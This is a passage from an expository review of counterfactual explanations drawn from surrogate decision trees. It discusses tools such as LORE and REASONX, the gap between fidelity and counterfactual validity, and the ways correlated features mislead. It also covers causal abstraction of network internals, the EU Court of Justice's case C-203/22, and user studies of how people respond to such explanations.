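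In 2018, Guidotti and colleagues suggested extracting tags or concepts from images and text and putting them in a table, but left this to future work. In 2026, State and colleagues still described the extension to text and images as "non-trivial", and mentioned concepts as one possible solution for images. A concept such as "has eight legs" would make a better explanation than a patch, but using it requires detecting the concept reliably and producing a version of the picture with six legs and everything else the same. If the altered picture also changes the animal's posture or the lighting, the network may respond to those changes, and the tree will show the legs as the cause of the difference.

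### Adding constraints, and getting no answer

State and colleagues' tool, REASONX, starts from an already trained tree. It turns each path into a set of linear constraints and lets the user add more to directly exclude impossible changes. For the young clerk, the user could require that the new age be no lower than the old one and that the job stay the same. The tool returns the regions that satisfy all the constraints, or the closest input within each region. The user can also leave a feature open, for example by asking about all 22-year-old clerks with incomes below 1000, or require that a counterfactual work for two trees at once.

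The last option is useful when a lender retrains its model. State and colleagues split an income dataset in half and trained a tree on each half. For one person, the first tree changed its output at a capital gain of 5095.5 and the second at 5119. A capital gain between these figures would be a valid counterfactual for the first tree but not for the second. Requiring counterfactuals to satisfy both trees excludes this range, but it doesn't guarantee that they will hold for a model trained later.

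State and colleagues tested the tool on five datasets, with 100 cases from each and trees at most three levels deep. They explained an XGBoost model rather than a neural network. For the local trees, they generated 10,000 inputs around each case. They kept every categorical and ordinal feature fixed (ordinal features have ordered levels, such as education) and let each continuous feature vary by up to one standard deviation. The table shows how many features could vary, the fidelity of the trees, and the share of cases for which the tool found at least one contrastive rule.

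| Dataset | Features free to vary | Fidelity | Cases with a contrastive rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| South German Credit | 3 of 20 | 0.952 | 65% |
| Australian Credit Approval | 6 of 14 | 0.991 | 80% |
| Adult Income | 4 of 8 | 0.946 | 100% |
| Default of Credit Card Clients | 8 of 11 | 0.994 | 96% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 10 of 10 | 0.874 | 100% |

On the German data, the trees agreed with the model 95 percent of the time, yet a third of the applicants got no contrastive rule. State and colleagues say this is because the generated inputs sometimes don't cross the model's decision boundary, so the tree has no examples of the other output. This can happen with the loan network. Suppose the standard deviation of income is 250. The inputs around the young clerk then have incomes from 550 to 1050, all with the same job, and the network refuses them all, whatever their age. A tree consisting of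 a single "refuse" leaf copies these outputs perfectly, so its fidelity is 1 even though it has no path to a loan.

The table fits this explanation. The tool most often found nothing on the German and Australian data, where the smallest shares of the features were free to vary, while the dataset with the lowest fidelity produced a rule every time. Five datasets aren't many, and they differ in other ways, but high fidelity doesn't guarantee an answer. LORE is less prone to this problem because one of its searches specifically targets the other output. The German trees also can't include any of the 17 ordinal features, which never varied, even if changing one would reverse the model's output.

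Global trees can leave a case without an answer simply because the tool normally declines to explain an output that the tree gets wrong. This is why, on the German data, the global tree's fidelity (0.767) was close to the share of cases for which it gave contrastive rules (77 percent).

State and colleagues also compared REASONX with DiCE, which searches for altered inputs without using a tree. With a global tree on the income data, REASONX found counterfactuals at an average distance of 0.065 or less, compared with at least 0.82 for DiCE, but it answered only 96 percent of the queries, while DiCE answered all of them. The distances aren't quite comparable, because REASONX measures the distance to the tree's boundary. A tree that puts its threshold at 950 instead of 1100 gives a closer counterfactual because its threshold is wrong. State and colleagues provide a way to check REASONX's rules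 against the original model, but their comparison of distances doesn't account for the results of that check.

Increasing the tree's depth from three levels to five raised its fidelity to the model slightly, from 0.921 to 0.948, but also raised the average number of contrastive rules per person from about 4 to 14. Depth also affected the share of people whose output would change if only their recorded sex changed. State and colleagues found a share of 6.9 percent with three levels, 5.2 percent with four and 4.8 percent with five, although all three trees copied the same XGBoost model.

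It is unclear how well these results carry over to neural networks. An XGBoost model changes its output at fixed values of single features, as the surrogate tree does, while a network's boundary can be slanted. Under the invented rule from earlier, an applicant gets a loan if 0.05 × age + 0.002 × income > 3, so the income required falls from 1000 at age 20 to 750 at age 30. A tree with ordinary tests has to approximate this slope with steps. A single threshold of 875 for everyone in their twenties, midway between the two, would be too low for a 22-year-old, who needs more than 950. More steps would reduce the error but make the tree larger.

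### Converting a model exactly

For a ReLU network, one can avoid approximation altogether by using the equivalent tree described at the start. The cost is size, although the limit of about a million leaves for two layers of ten units is too pessimistic when there are few features. Each unit in the first layer divides feature space with a flat boundary, and n such boundaries in a space with d features create at most

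C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d)

regions, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With ten units and three features (age, income and a number for the job), this gives 1 + 10 + 45 + 120 = 176. The second layer can divide each of these into at most 176 again, so the whole tree needs no more than 30,976 leaves. But a single layer of 100 units with 20 features already allows more than 5 × 10²⁰ regions, far too many to store.

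Even the small tree is hard to read, because each path can contain 20 tests, one for each unit, and every test combines age, income and job. A person could check the arithmetic for one applicant, but the path doesn't show that income was what mattered.

The counterfactual can still be readable. The network is a linear formula within each region, so the kind of optimisation that Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada use for oblique trees can find the smallest change in each region that would get the applicant a loan. The smallest of these changes is the counterfactual. If only income may change, the answer is "above 1100", which is true of the network and as easy to understand as the answer from the loan tree, but the applicant no longer gets the short list of tests behind it. Most networks in use are much too large to search this way. For those that are small enough, this seems a better source of counterfactuals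 than a surrogate, since it doesn't depend on a sample of inputs.

In 2020, Lee and Jaakkola used the connection in the other direction, designing networks that are equivalent to oblique trees from the start. They showed that M units are enough to represent a tree with 2ᴹ leaves. This makes the tree compact to store and train, but reading all of it still means going through every leaf.

A single tree can also reproduce an ensemble of trees. In 2020, Vidal and Schiffer gave a method for finding the smallest tree with exactly the same outputs as a given ensemble, which they call a born-again tree. Each test still concerns one feature, so it is as readable as a test in the loan tree, but there can be a great many tests. The XGBoost models in Bewley and colleagues' main tests had 50 trees with up to eight leaves each, or up to 350 tests in total. If 350 tests were spread evenly over ten features,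 each feature would have 35 thresholds and therefore 36 intervals, which would combine into 36¹⁰ boxes, or about 3.7 quadrillion. An exact tree can merge neighbouring boxes that have the same output, so it may be far smaller, but it is not guaranteed to be short enough to read.

One could also keep the tree small and train it better. Ordinary algorithms choose the root test first and never revise it, even if a different choice would have allowed better tests further down. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) instead trains all the tests together by gradient descent, the basic technique used to train neural networks, while keeping each test to a single feature. The technique doesn't depend on where the labels come from, so one could train such a tree on a network's outputs near one applicant and use it as a local surrogate. It might fit those outputs with fewer tests than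 an ordinary tree. But it would learn from the same sample of inputs, and if all the clerks in that sample had incomes below 1100, it would have no path to a loan either.

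## Whether the network relies on what the tree names

Suppose a surrogate tree for the lender's network gives the young clerk the answer "if your income had been above 950, you would have got the loan". Someone who accepts this as an explanation of the network's decision may be assuming any of four things:

1. The tree and the network give the same outputs on the inputs used to compare them.
2. The change in the answer would also change the network's output.
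3. If the answer lists several changes, the network's output depends on every one of them.
4. The network's internal computation uses these features in something like the way the tree does.

Each of these four claims can be true while the next is false. A fidelity score is evidence only for the weakest claim, that the tree's outputs match the network's.

### Two features that usually go together

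A hypothetical network takes two yes-or-no features as input. Feature a is 1 if the applicant has a savings account with the bank, and b is 1 if the applicant's salary is paid into an account there. The network grants a loan exactly when b is 1. Most customers have both accounts or neither, and the surrogate tree tests only a.

| Savings account (a) | Salary account (b) | Records | Network | Tree |
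|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 490 | refuse | refuse |
| 1 | 1 | 490 | grant | grant |
| 0 | 1 | 10 | grant | refuse |
| 1 | 0 | 10 | refuse | grant |

The tree matches the network on 980 of 1,000 records, a fidelity of 98 percent. An applicant with neither account asks why the bank refused the loan, and the tree's only path to a loan gives "if you had had a savings account, you would have got the loan". But when a is changed to 1 and b stays at 0, the network still outputs a refusal. The same happens for all 490 applicants with neither account, so the counterfactual validity for this group is zero.

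The fidelity score averages over existing records. The counterfactual changes each of these applicants' records from a very common kind to a very rare one, and the tree is wrong about every record of that rare kind.

A tree might test a instead of b because b isn't in its table. A network can take hundreds of inputs, and someone may have given the tree only the dozen that people can easily read. The tree might also test a because its sample is too small. A random sample of 30 of these records will more likely than not include none of the 20 mixed ones. In that case, a and b fit the network's outputs equally well, so the choice between them is arbitrary.

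*Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Chou, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) mentions networks for reading medical X-rays that had learned to detect a metal token that technicians used. If the token usually appeared together with certain medical findings, a tree that had only the findings as features could copy such a network quite well. The tree would then explain the network's output by a finding that the network might not be using.

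Cynthia Rudin gave a similar warning in 2019, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A model that predicts whether someone will be rearrested may use age and criminal history but not race. Because both are correlated with race in the data, a fairly accurate surrogate could wrongly attribute a prediction to the person's race.

### How often the counterfactuals work

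In their 2018 tests, Guidotti and colleagues also compared the tree with the original model on each altered input, for LORE and the four other ways of choosing the tree's training inputs. The table gives averages over all their datasets and kinds of model, with no separate figure for neural networks.

| Source of the tree's training inputs | Fidelity | Agreement on the original input | Agreement on the altered input |
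|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic search (LORE) | 0.993 | 0.962 | 0.588 |
| 100 nearest cases | 0.855 | 0.924 | 0.349 |
| Nearest cases plus random ones | 0.904 | 0.946 | 0.494 |
| The same, thinned out | 0.869 | 0.916 | 0.501 |
| The same, balanced by duplication | 0.965 | 0.968 | 0.491 |

LORE's trees matched the models almost perfectly on their training inputs but agreed with them on only 59 percent of the altered inputs, which was still the highest agreement of the five methods. In the last three rows, fidelity ranges from 0.869 to 0.965, but agreement on the altered inputs stays at about one half, and the tree with the lowest fidelity agrees slightly more often than the other two. Five methods are too few to establish a pattern, but here a higher fidelity score did not reliably indicate whether the counterfactuals worked.

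A counterfactual is valid if it changes the model's output, and agreement between the tree and the model on the altered input doesn't guarantee that. If the tree disagreed with the model on the original input, agreement on the altered one means that the model's output did not change. This affects at most the 3.8 percent of cases where LORE's tree and the model disagreed at the start, so between 55 and 63 percent of the counterfactuals changed the model's output.

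LORE's altered inputs are a hard test because they lie just past a threshold. With the tree's threshold for young clerks at 950 and the network's at 1100, LORE would propose an income of about 951, which the network refuses. But if one tested the rule "income above 950" on incomes spread evenly from 950 to 3000, the network would grant a loan for 93 percent of them. This fits LORE's higher average of 0.756 for inputs anywhere inside the counterfactual rules. (The scores aren't strictly comparable, because the higher one is an F1 score.)

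One fix is to add a margin and tell the clerk 1200 instead of 951. The answer is then more likely to work, but the clerk would be told to get a bigger raise than necessary. A margin doesn't help the applicant without a savings account, because it changes only the threshold, and the tree has the wrong feature.

### Checking a whole rule

"Income above 950" covers many possible applicants, so one successful test isn't enough to confirm it. State and colleagues built a check into REASONX that draws 10,000 random points from the region a contrastive rule describes, runs the original model on each, and reports the share that get the rule's output. If the rule fixes every feature, the region is a single point and one run is enough.

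One of their examples is a rule from a tree that imitates an XGBoost model with a fidelity of 0.921. The rule scored 0.9982, so the model gave a different output for only about 18 of the 10,000 points. A rule can thus be much more reliable than the tree it comes from, but it can also be much less reliable. State and colleagues note that when a leaf's fidelity is below 1, adding constraints can change that fidelity substantially, so the program has to estimate it again. For instance, a leaf might match the network on 190 of 200 inputs, but if 12 of the 200 are young clerks and the network disagrees on eight of those, advice based on the leaf is unreliable for young clerks.

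The check works only if the rule fixes every categorical and ordinal feature and puts bounds on the others, because sampling is otherwise computationally intractable. REASONX could therefore score "work as a teacher" but not "work as anything but a clerk". The check also samples the region evenly, regardless of which combinations of features really occur. State and colleagues considered estimating the real distribution from data but noted that a dataset may contain too few cases inside the region for a reliable estimate.

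The accuracy threshold in the method of Bewley and colleagues does use real cases. This is a check against the model itself, which is more than a fidelity score provides, but correlated features can defeat it. Consider again the rule "has a savings account":

- Of the 500 recorded customers with a savings account, the network grants loans to 490, or 98 percent. The rule would pass with the threshold set at 95 percent.
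- If one samples evenly, so that half the customers with savings accounts also have a salary account, the network grants 50 percent.
- If one changes only the savings account and leaves the applicant without a salary account, the network grants none.

All three figures are correct, but only the last answers the applicant's question, because a counterfactual as Wachter and colleagues define it keeps everything else the same. The 98 percent measures how often people with savings accounts get loans, not what would happen if this applicant opened one.

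Chou and colleagues object that the major counterfactual methods provide spurious correlations instead of causes and effects. This seems right about a counterfactual that someone reads from a surrogate and never checks, but too strong for one that has been run through the network. Changing one input, holding the rest fixed and rerunning the network is an experiment that shows what causes the network's output.

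### Valid answers that ask for too much

A counterfactual can change the network's output and still be misleading. Suppose the surrogate tree for the same two-feature network tests feature a first. It refuses the loan if a is 0; otherwise it tests b and grants the loan only if b is 1. This tree is wrong only about the ten people who have a salary account but no savings account, so its fidelity is 99 percent.

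For an applicant with neither account, the tree has only one path to a loan, so the answer is "if you had had a savings account and a salary account". This answer is valid for all 490 people who would receive it, because the network grants a loan to anyone with both accounts. But the network ignores savings accounts, so opening one would not help any of them get a loan.

The methods for removing redundant conditions don't help here, because neither change is redundant within the tree. Changing only b in the tree still leads to a refusal. The only way to find out that the savings account makes no difference to the network's decision is to run the network on an applicant with b changed and a left alone.

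The same doubt applies to answers from real data. In one example from Bewley and colleagues, a model predicts a low income for an unmarried 45-year-old who has no degree and works 35 hours a week. According to their rule, the prediction would probably be a high income if this person were married and had at least a bachelor's degree, provided their age stayed between 40 and 51 and their hours did not exceed 40. The rule has passed a test on the population it covers, but that test doesn't show whether the degree alone or the marriage alone would have been enough for this person. Running the model twice more, once with each change, would settle that.

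A counterfactual with k changes has 2ᵏ − 2 smaller combinations to test, which is two for k = 2, six for k = 3 and 1,022 for k = 10. If each change can only help the applicant, k tests are enough, each undoing a single change and keeping the rest. Otherwise, these k tests can miss a smaller combination that works. For example, a network might grant a loan after three changes, refuse it after any two of them, and grant it after the first alone.

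The network may use a feature even when changing that feature turns out to be unnecessary. If it granted a loan to anyone with *either* account, "open both" would be a valid answer and one could drop either half of it, even though the network uses both features. These tests are therefore good for shortening an answer, but finding out whether the network ever uses savings accounts also requires varying that feature for other applicants.

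### Equally good copies with different features

Two trees that copy the network equally well will probably often name substantially different features, which would make a tree's features an unreliable guide to the network's. Vidal and Ferry describe how models with nearly identical predictive performance can rely on different features, which the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect. They are writing about models trained on data, but a surrogate is also a trained model, with another model's outputs as its data.

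In the two-account example, a sample with no mixed records produces a tree that tests either a or b, and both possible trees have perfect fidelity on that sample. Repeated runs of LORE on a single case showed a milder form of this, producing rules that shared only some of their features.

Different methods can disagree even more. Guidotti and colleagues show LORE's and Anchor's explanations for one applicant in the German credit data. LORE's rule has four conditions: a credit amount above 836, owning a home, having no other debtors, and a "critical" credit history. Anchor's rule shares only the credit history condition and adds a loan of at most 18 months. LORE's counterfactuals are a smaller credit amount or a better credit history, whereas someone reading Anchor's rule would wonder whether a different loan length would change the decision.

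These two rules don't contradict each other, because a model can have several sufficient conditions for the same output, just as one path in a decision tree can have many sufficient reasons. The difference between them doesn't prove that either is wrong, but it would be a mistake to read either as a list of what the model uses.

A tree can also omit a feature that the model does use. The test in which State and colleagues changed only a person's recorded sex was part of a search for bias. The table adds their results for age and race, and for trees trained directly on the data, as shares of the 1,000 people whose output the change reversed:

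| Tree | Depth | Age alone | Race alone | Sex alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the data | 3 | 4.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on the data | 4 | 8.1% | 0% | 11.5% |
| Trained on the data | 5 | 9.5% | 0% | 12.0% |
| Surrogate for XGBoost | 3 | 5.1% | 0% | 6.9% |
| Surrogate for XGBoost | 4 | 3.9% | 0% | 5.2% |
| Surrogate for XGBoost | 5 | 4.2% | 0% | 4.8% |

The differences between the surrogates are small, from a few people to a couple of dozen in a thousand. But in the trees trained on the data, changing sex never reverses an output when the tree has three levels, and reverses it for 115 people when the tree has four. A tree with three levels has at most seven tests, so it can easily leave out a feature. Race could be missing from the surrogates for the same reason. State and colleagues write that the XGBoost model, or at least its surrogate, appears less affected by bias than the tree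 trained on the data. It would be safer to test the XGBoost model directly, by changing the recorded race or sex of the same 1,000 people and rerunning it.

The surrogate trees that test a and b give the same output for 980 of the 1,000 records and different outputs for the other 20. Running the network on just one of these 20 shows which tree has the right feature. So it may be worth growing several trees instead of one and running the network on inputs where they disagree.

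### True of the network, but of little else

Even a counterfactual that the network confirms can be an accident of training. Suppose the lender's records include no clerk with an income between 840 and 845, and the network grants loans to clerks in that gap but refuses those just above and below it. "If your income had been 842, you would have got the loan" is then true of the network, but nothing in the lender's records supports it.

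In *The Dangers of Post-hoc Interpretability* (2019), Laugel and colleagues call a counterfactual justified if a continuous path connects it to a real training case that the model classified correctly, and the model's output never changes along that path. The income of 842 is unjustified because every path from it to a real successful applicant passes through refusals. Since they can't check every point on a path, they generate many points and look for a chain of closely spaced ones. They found that the risk of unjustified counterfactuals was high on several datasets and that most methods at the time did not distinguish them from justified ones.

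A surrogate tree might help here. A small tree can't reproduce every small pocket in the network's outputs, so it is less likely than a direct search to send someone into one. Bewley and colleagues also guard against this by requiring a rule to cover a minimum share of real cases. As with impossible changes, filtering out these answers suits an applicant looking for advice but not an auditor, who would want to know that the network has such a pocket.

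A surrogate that closely imitates a network can still predict the data much less accurately than the network does. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a neural network to predict medical insurance costs, then trained a linear model to imitate the network. He evaluated both with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average. The surrogate's R² was 0.92 against the network's outputs but only 0.67 against the actual costs. The network scored 0.87 on the actual costs, and an ordinary linear model trained directly on the data scored 0.78. So the surrogate copied most of what the network did but lost what made the network better than a simple model. The experiment used linear surrogates, but a tree's fidelity score would not rule out the same result.

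### Inside the network

If changing b alone changes the network's output, the network's computation must depend on b somehow. What doesn't follow is that the network contains anything like the tree's test. Two very small networks can illustrate this. Network A simply passes b to its output. Network B has two internal units,

h₁ = max(0, a + b) and h₂ = max(0, a),

and its output is h₁ − h₂. Both grant a loan if the output is above 0.5.

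| a | b | h₁ | h₂ | Output of B | Output of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two networks' outputs are identical, so no experiment with these four inputs can distinguish them. For both networks, the counterfactual "if you had had a salary account" is valid and its one change is necessary. But in network B, the savings account goes into both units and then cancels out, and neither unit holds b by itself.

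This difference matters because the two networks may disagree about new applicants, even though they agree about all of these. Suppose the bank starts recording a missing answer about savings accounts as −1. For an applicant with a salary account and a missing answer, network A still outputs 1. In network B, h₁ is max(0, −1 + 1) = 0 and h₂ is also 0, so the output is 0, which means the loan is refused. The bank could have foreseen this if it had known the internal computation, but not from a surrogate trained on the old records.

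Researchers can study the internal computation by intervening on activations, the values that the units take during a run. Commonly, they copy an activation from one run into another and observe how the output changes. In network B, both units are 0 for an applicant with neither account, while an applicant with only a salary account has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. Copying h₁ from the second applicant's run into the first's changes the output from 0 to 1, so h₁ accounts for the difference in output between these two applicants.

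Changing only part of a computation can, however, produce a state that neither of the inputs being compared would produce, and perhaps no real input would. If someone copies h₁ from an applicant who has only a savings account, where both units are 1, the rerun has h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 0. The network then grants the loan, although it refuses both applicants involved. This could be mistaken for evidence that a savings account helps. Copying both units together gives the right result, a refusal.

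A more systematic approach starts from a hypothesis about the whole computation. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021), Geiger and colleagues match the variables of a simple causal model with groups of units in a network, then swap those units' values between runs and check whether the output changes as the simple model predicts. A surrogate tree could serve as the simple model. For network B, one would match the tree's test of b with the difference h₁ − h₂, and swapping that difference between applicants would always have the predicted effect. Unlike comparing outputs, this provides evidence for the fourth claim, that the network computes something like the tree's test.

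For networks of a realistic size, somebody has to find the matching units, and a flexible enough search may find a match that holds only on the inputs tried. The method also requires access to the network's internals, which a bank that rents its model from another company probably doesn't have. Many purposes don't require the method at all. For example, an applicant who wants to know what would get them a loan only needs the counterfactual to be valid and to contain no idle changes.

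### Correcting the tree or doing without the network

The simplest response to all these failures is to test every counterfactual on the network before showing it to anyone. Guidotti and colleagues assume that the original model can be queried as often as necessary, and whoever built the surrogate must have been able to query it thousands of times. Testing a counterfactual takes only one more query, so there is little excuse for skipping it. But the applicant usually can't run this test and has to trust that the lender did.

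Testing identifies false answers but doesn't correct them. Given LORE's results, a lender would have to discard about four in ten answers. It could then try another path in the tree or use the failure to improve the tree. If the network refuses the clerk at 951, the lender can add that input to the training sample with the label "refuse", and the tree grown from the larger sample will have a higher threshold.

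For a single number, bisection is quicker. Suppose the network refuses the clerk a loan at an income of 850 and grants it at 1150. If it also refuses at the midpoint, 1000, the output must change somewhere between 1000 and 1150. Each further test halves the interval, which is less than one unit wide after nine tests in all. The tree is used only to choose income as the feature to vary, and the threshold comes from the network's own outputs. The search finds one income at which the output changes, but there may be others.

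Refining the tree doesn't help if it lacks the feature that matters. In the two-account example, a tree whose table contains only *a* will have applicants with identical features but different outputs, however many examples are added. Such conflicts are at least a sign that something is missing.

Testing also never covers a whole region. If the network had given the output the tree predicts at all 10,000 random points, one could be fairly confident that it gives a different output on less than about 0.03 percent of the region, but a small pocket of refusals could remain. Vidal and Ferry survey methods that turn such questions into optimisation problems and can return a formal guarantee. These problems are often very hard to solve in general, and scale remains the main obstacle. The best solvers are, however, between a thousand and a million times faster than in the early 2000s, partly because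 of better hardware.

Rudin recommends using an interpretable model for the decisions instead of building surrogates. She argues that a surrogate with perfect fidelity would make the original model unnecessary, and that any other surrogate is wrong in some cases. This is a strong argument against trusting an unchecked surrogate. It is weaker against a counterfactual that someone has tested on the network, because that counterfactual can be true even if the tree is wrong about many other inputs.

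The accuracy lost by using an interpretable model varies. In a simple comparison on an income dataset, State and colleagues found that a decision tree with only three levels was right for 80.2 percent of people, a neural network for 81.4 percent and an XGBoost model for 85.1 percent. Replacing the neural network with the tree would have barely reduced accuracy, but replacing the XGBoost model would have raised the error rate from 14.9 to 19.8 percent, about a third more mistakes, which a lender would notice. Vidal and Ferry say that many different models commonly perform about equally well on a task, which is known as the Rashomon effect. When that happens, there is a fair chance that one of them is simple.

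For a loan decided on a dozen readable features, it seems reasonable to try an interpretable model first and to ask anyone who prefers a network to show what advantage it offers. A small tree is rarely a serious alternative for images and text, which have no short list of readable features. This advice also doesn't help an applicant whom a network has already refused.

### What the EU Court of Justice said

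European law gives some indication of how much an explanation has to establish. The General Data Protection Regulation gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice considered what this means in case C-203/22, decided in February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing ten euros a month because an automated assessment rated her credit as insufficient. She wanted to know how the assessment company had reached that result.

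The Court held that the company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The Court added that a national court could find it sufficient to tell her to what extent a variation in her data would have led to a different result.

That is close to a description of a counterfactual explanation. The Court did not rule on surrogate trees, but its wording seems to exclude an untested counterfactual read from a surrogate tree. "If you had had a savings account" describes how a variation in the data would have changed the tree's output, but the company did not use the tree to make its decision. A counterfactual that the company has tested on the real system does state how a variation would have changed the result.

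It is less clear whether the answer may include changes that aren't needed to alter the decision. An applicant told to open two accounts when one would be enough has been told something true about a variation in her data, but she has probably been given a false idea of the principles applied. Judging this doesn't seem to require knowing anything about the network's activations. If a full description of every step is the wrong kind of answer, a description of units h₁ and h₂ would hardly be better.

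## What people learn from these explanations

Suppose the lender gives the young clerk a counterfactual that is true of its model and contains no unnecessary changes. Only tests with people can show whether the clerk learns anything from it. Researchers have measured several outcomes that are easy to confuse:

- how satisfied people are with an explanation, and how much they say they trust it
- how well they predict the system's output for new cases, such as whether the bank would lend to a 30-year-old clerk with an income of 1000
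- how well they perform a task with the system's help
- whether they reject the system's advice when it is wrong

Most people who propose new methods measure none of these. Only 7 percent of papers proposing ways to generate counterfactuals included any evaluation with users, according to a count cited in *Improving Understanding and Trust in AI* (Röber, Goedhart and colleagues, 2026).

### Contrasts in a diabetes task

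Van der Waa, who helped develop Foil Trees, later tested contrastive explanations on people. For *Evaluating XAI* (2021), van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues asked healthy volunteers to imagine they had type 1 diabetes and decide whether to take more or less insulin than usual. Each situation listed three factors, such as planned exercise, temperature and hours of sleep. A fictitious computer system advised the volunteers using a few handwritten rules, for example a lower dose for anyone planning more than 17 minutes of exercise.

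One group saw a statement of the threshold at which the advice would have changed. One can read this kind of statement from a decision tree, although no tree was involved here. A second group saw two similar past situations, one where the given advice had been right and one where the alternative had been right. A third group saw only the advice.

In the first experiment, 45 people went through 18 situations with the advice, then 30 new ones without it. For each new situation, they predicted the advice and picked the factor that decided it. The group that had seen rules was clearly better at picking the factor. The type of explanation accounted for about 41 percent of the variation in these scores (partial eta squared 0.414), a large effect. People without explanations already got nearly 70 percent right, compared with 33 percent for guessing. But neither type of explanation clearly helped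 people predict the advice.

The second experiment had 45 new participants and a system with the wrong thresholds for exercise, temperature and tension, so a third of its advice was wrong. In the first 18 situations, participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. They then made 30 more decisions with the advice and explanations but no feedback. The table compares each type of explanation with no explanation in both experiments.

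| Measure | Rules | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Picking the decisive factor | better | no clear difference |
| Predicting the advice | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Rating one's own understanding | higher | no clear difference |
| Following the advice | more often | more often |
| Choosing the right dose | no clear difference | no clear difference |

People who saw rules felt that they understood the system better. But across the first experiment, people's ratings of their own understanding had almost no correlation (−0.007) with their success in predicting the system's advice. The experiment probably had too few participants to detect a correlation below about 0.3, so there could still be a weak link.

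Van der Waa and colleagues conclude that explanations persuade people to follow advice even when it is wrong. They counted how often people followed the advice overall, without separating right advice from wrong, but one can partly work out the split from the number of correct decisions. With two doses to choose from, each extra time someone follows the advice adds a correct decision if the advice is right and removes one if it is wrong. So if someone follows the advice four more times and gets the same number of decisions right, the advice must have been wrong two of those times. The groups with explanations made slightly more correct decisions, so probably somewhat less than half of their extra agreement was with wrong advice, though the difference in correct decisions could easily be chance.

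The result for rules is also fragile. The difference between rules and no explanation is barely significant (p = 0.049, against the usual threshold of 0.05). Van der Waa and colleagues say the outcome was affected by their decision to exclude one participant, who followed the advice only a third of the time. The evidence that examples persuade people is stronger (p < 0.001).

### What people like

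Stepin and colleagues left testing with people to future work in their 2020 paper on decision trees and fuzzy rules. *An empirical study on how humans appreciate automated counterfactual explanations* (Stepin, Alonso-Moral and colleagues, 2022) then reported two surveys. Their model sorted beers into eight styles by colour, bitterness and strength. It was a set of fuzzy rules, which allow a condition to be partly true, so a beer can be somewhat amber and somewhat brown.

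Participants rated three kinds of counterfactual. To explain why a beer was a Belgian strong ale instead of a stout, the first method gave only "if color were black". The second described in words the acceptable ranges for all three features. The third gave exact values, a colour of 30.501 and a strength of 0.078.

In the first survey, 18 people rated all three kinds on scales from 1 to 7. The long verbal explanations scored highest for informativeness, averaging 5.09, against 4.94 for exact values and 4.64 for the short ones. But they were the least readable, at 4.21 compared with about 5.7 for the other two. In the second survey, 60 people each rated only one kind, on scales from 1 to 5. Average satisfaction was 3.22 for exact values, 3.10 for the short explanations and 2.86 for the long ones. These differences are small, since individual ratings typically varied by more than a point around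 the average.

Stepin and colleagues also computed a complexity score for each explanation from its length and the number of features and terms it used. In the first survey, higher complexity correlated strongly with lower readability (−0.87). In the second, complexity had no clear relationship with trust or satisfaction.

More than half of the participants had doctorates, and many worked on explainable AI. They rated each explanation's accuracy but couldn't run the classifier on the altered beer, so these ratings measure how accurate an explanation looks. Stepin and colleagues left out every beer the classifier had misclassified. This was sensible for comparing wording, but it means we can't learn from the surveys whether an attractive explanation makes people accept a wrong answer.

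One of the two studies in *Influence of context on users' views about explanations for decision-tree predictions* (Maruf, Zukerman and colleagues, 2023) used a tree that predicts whether someone has a high or low risk of coronary heart disease. Participants first saw a basic explanation that followed the path, then chose follow-up questions with the goal of understanding the system's reasoning, changing the prediction or keeping it. For all three goals, the most popular question was which changes would lead to a different prediction. Participants rated the answer as useful for all three goals, especially for changing the prediction.

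Many participants who wanted to keep a low-risk prediction also chose to ask which changes would leave it the same. In one example, the answer lists six factors, including weight and blood pressure, any one of which could change without affecting the prediction. In the young clerk's case, this kind of answer would show that the age condition is redundant.

Maruf and colleagues' results are good evidence that people want counterfactuals from decision trees. But the researchers measured people's views, and the insulin experiments show that how informed people feel can have little to do with how well they predict what a system will do.

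### Predicting the system and making decisions

Greta Warren, Mark Keane and Ruth Byrne compared counterfactual and causal explanations in a 2022 experiment with 127 people. Each participant saw one type of explanation for a simple system's judgments of whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. For a refused loan, a counterfactual explanation would be "if you had asked for less, you would have got the loan", and a causal one would be "you didn't get the loan because you asked for a lot". In a decision tree, a causal explanation describes the path the input took, while a counterfactual describes a path to the foil.

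People who saw counterfactuals predicted the system's decisions better than people without explanations, but no better than people who saw causal explanations. They were more satisfied with the counterfactuals, though, and trusted them more. Participants also understood explanations about categorical features more easily than those about continuous ones. So the young clerk might learn more easily from "with another job" than from "with an income above 900", though the second is probably more useful advice.

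In their review of earlier work, Röber and colleagues list Warren and colleagues both among researchers who found that counterfactuals improve measured understanding and among those who could not confirm it. Both descriptions are defensible because counterfactuals in Warren and colleagues' experiment did better than no explanation but not better than causal explanations.

Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne tested separately how explanations helped people predict a system's decisions and make decisions themselves, in four experiments with 731 people published in 2023. Some cases were about alcohol and driving, a familiar subject for most people, and others were about chemical safety. People judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but counterfactuals did not help them predict the system's decisions any better. When people made the decisions themselves, counterfactuals improved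 their accuracy more than causal explanations did. Celar and Byrne think this is because a counterfactual makes people consider more possibilities.

Contrast may not always make explanations more helpful. Van der Waa and colleagues describe older work by Lim and colleagues in which rule-based explanations helped people understand a system, and explanations of why it had acted as it did helped more than explanations of why it had not done something else.

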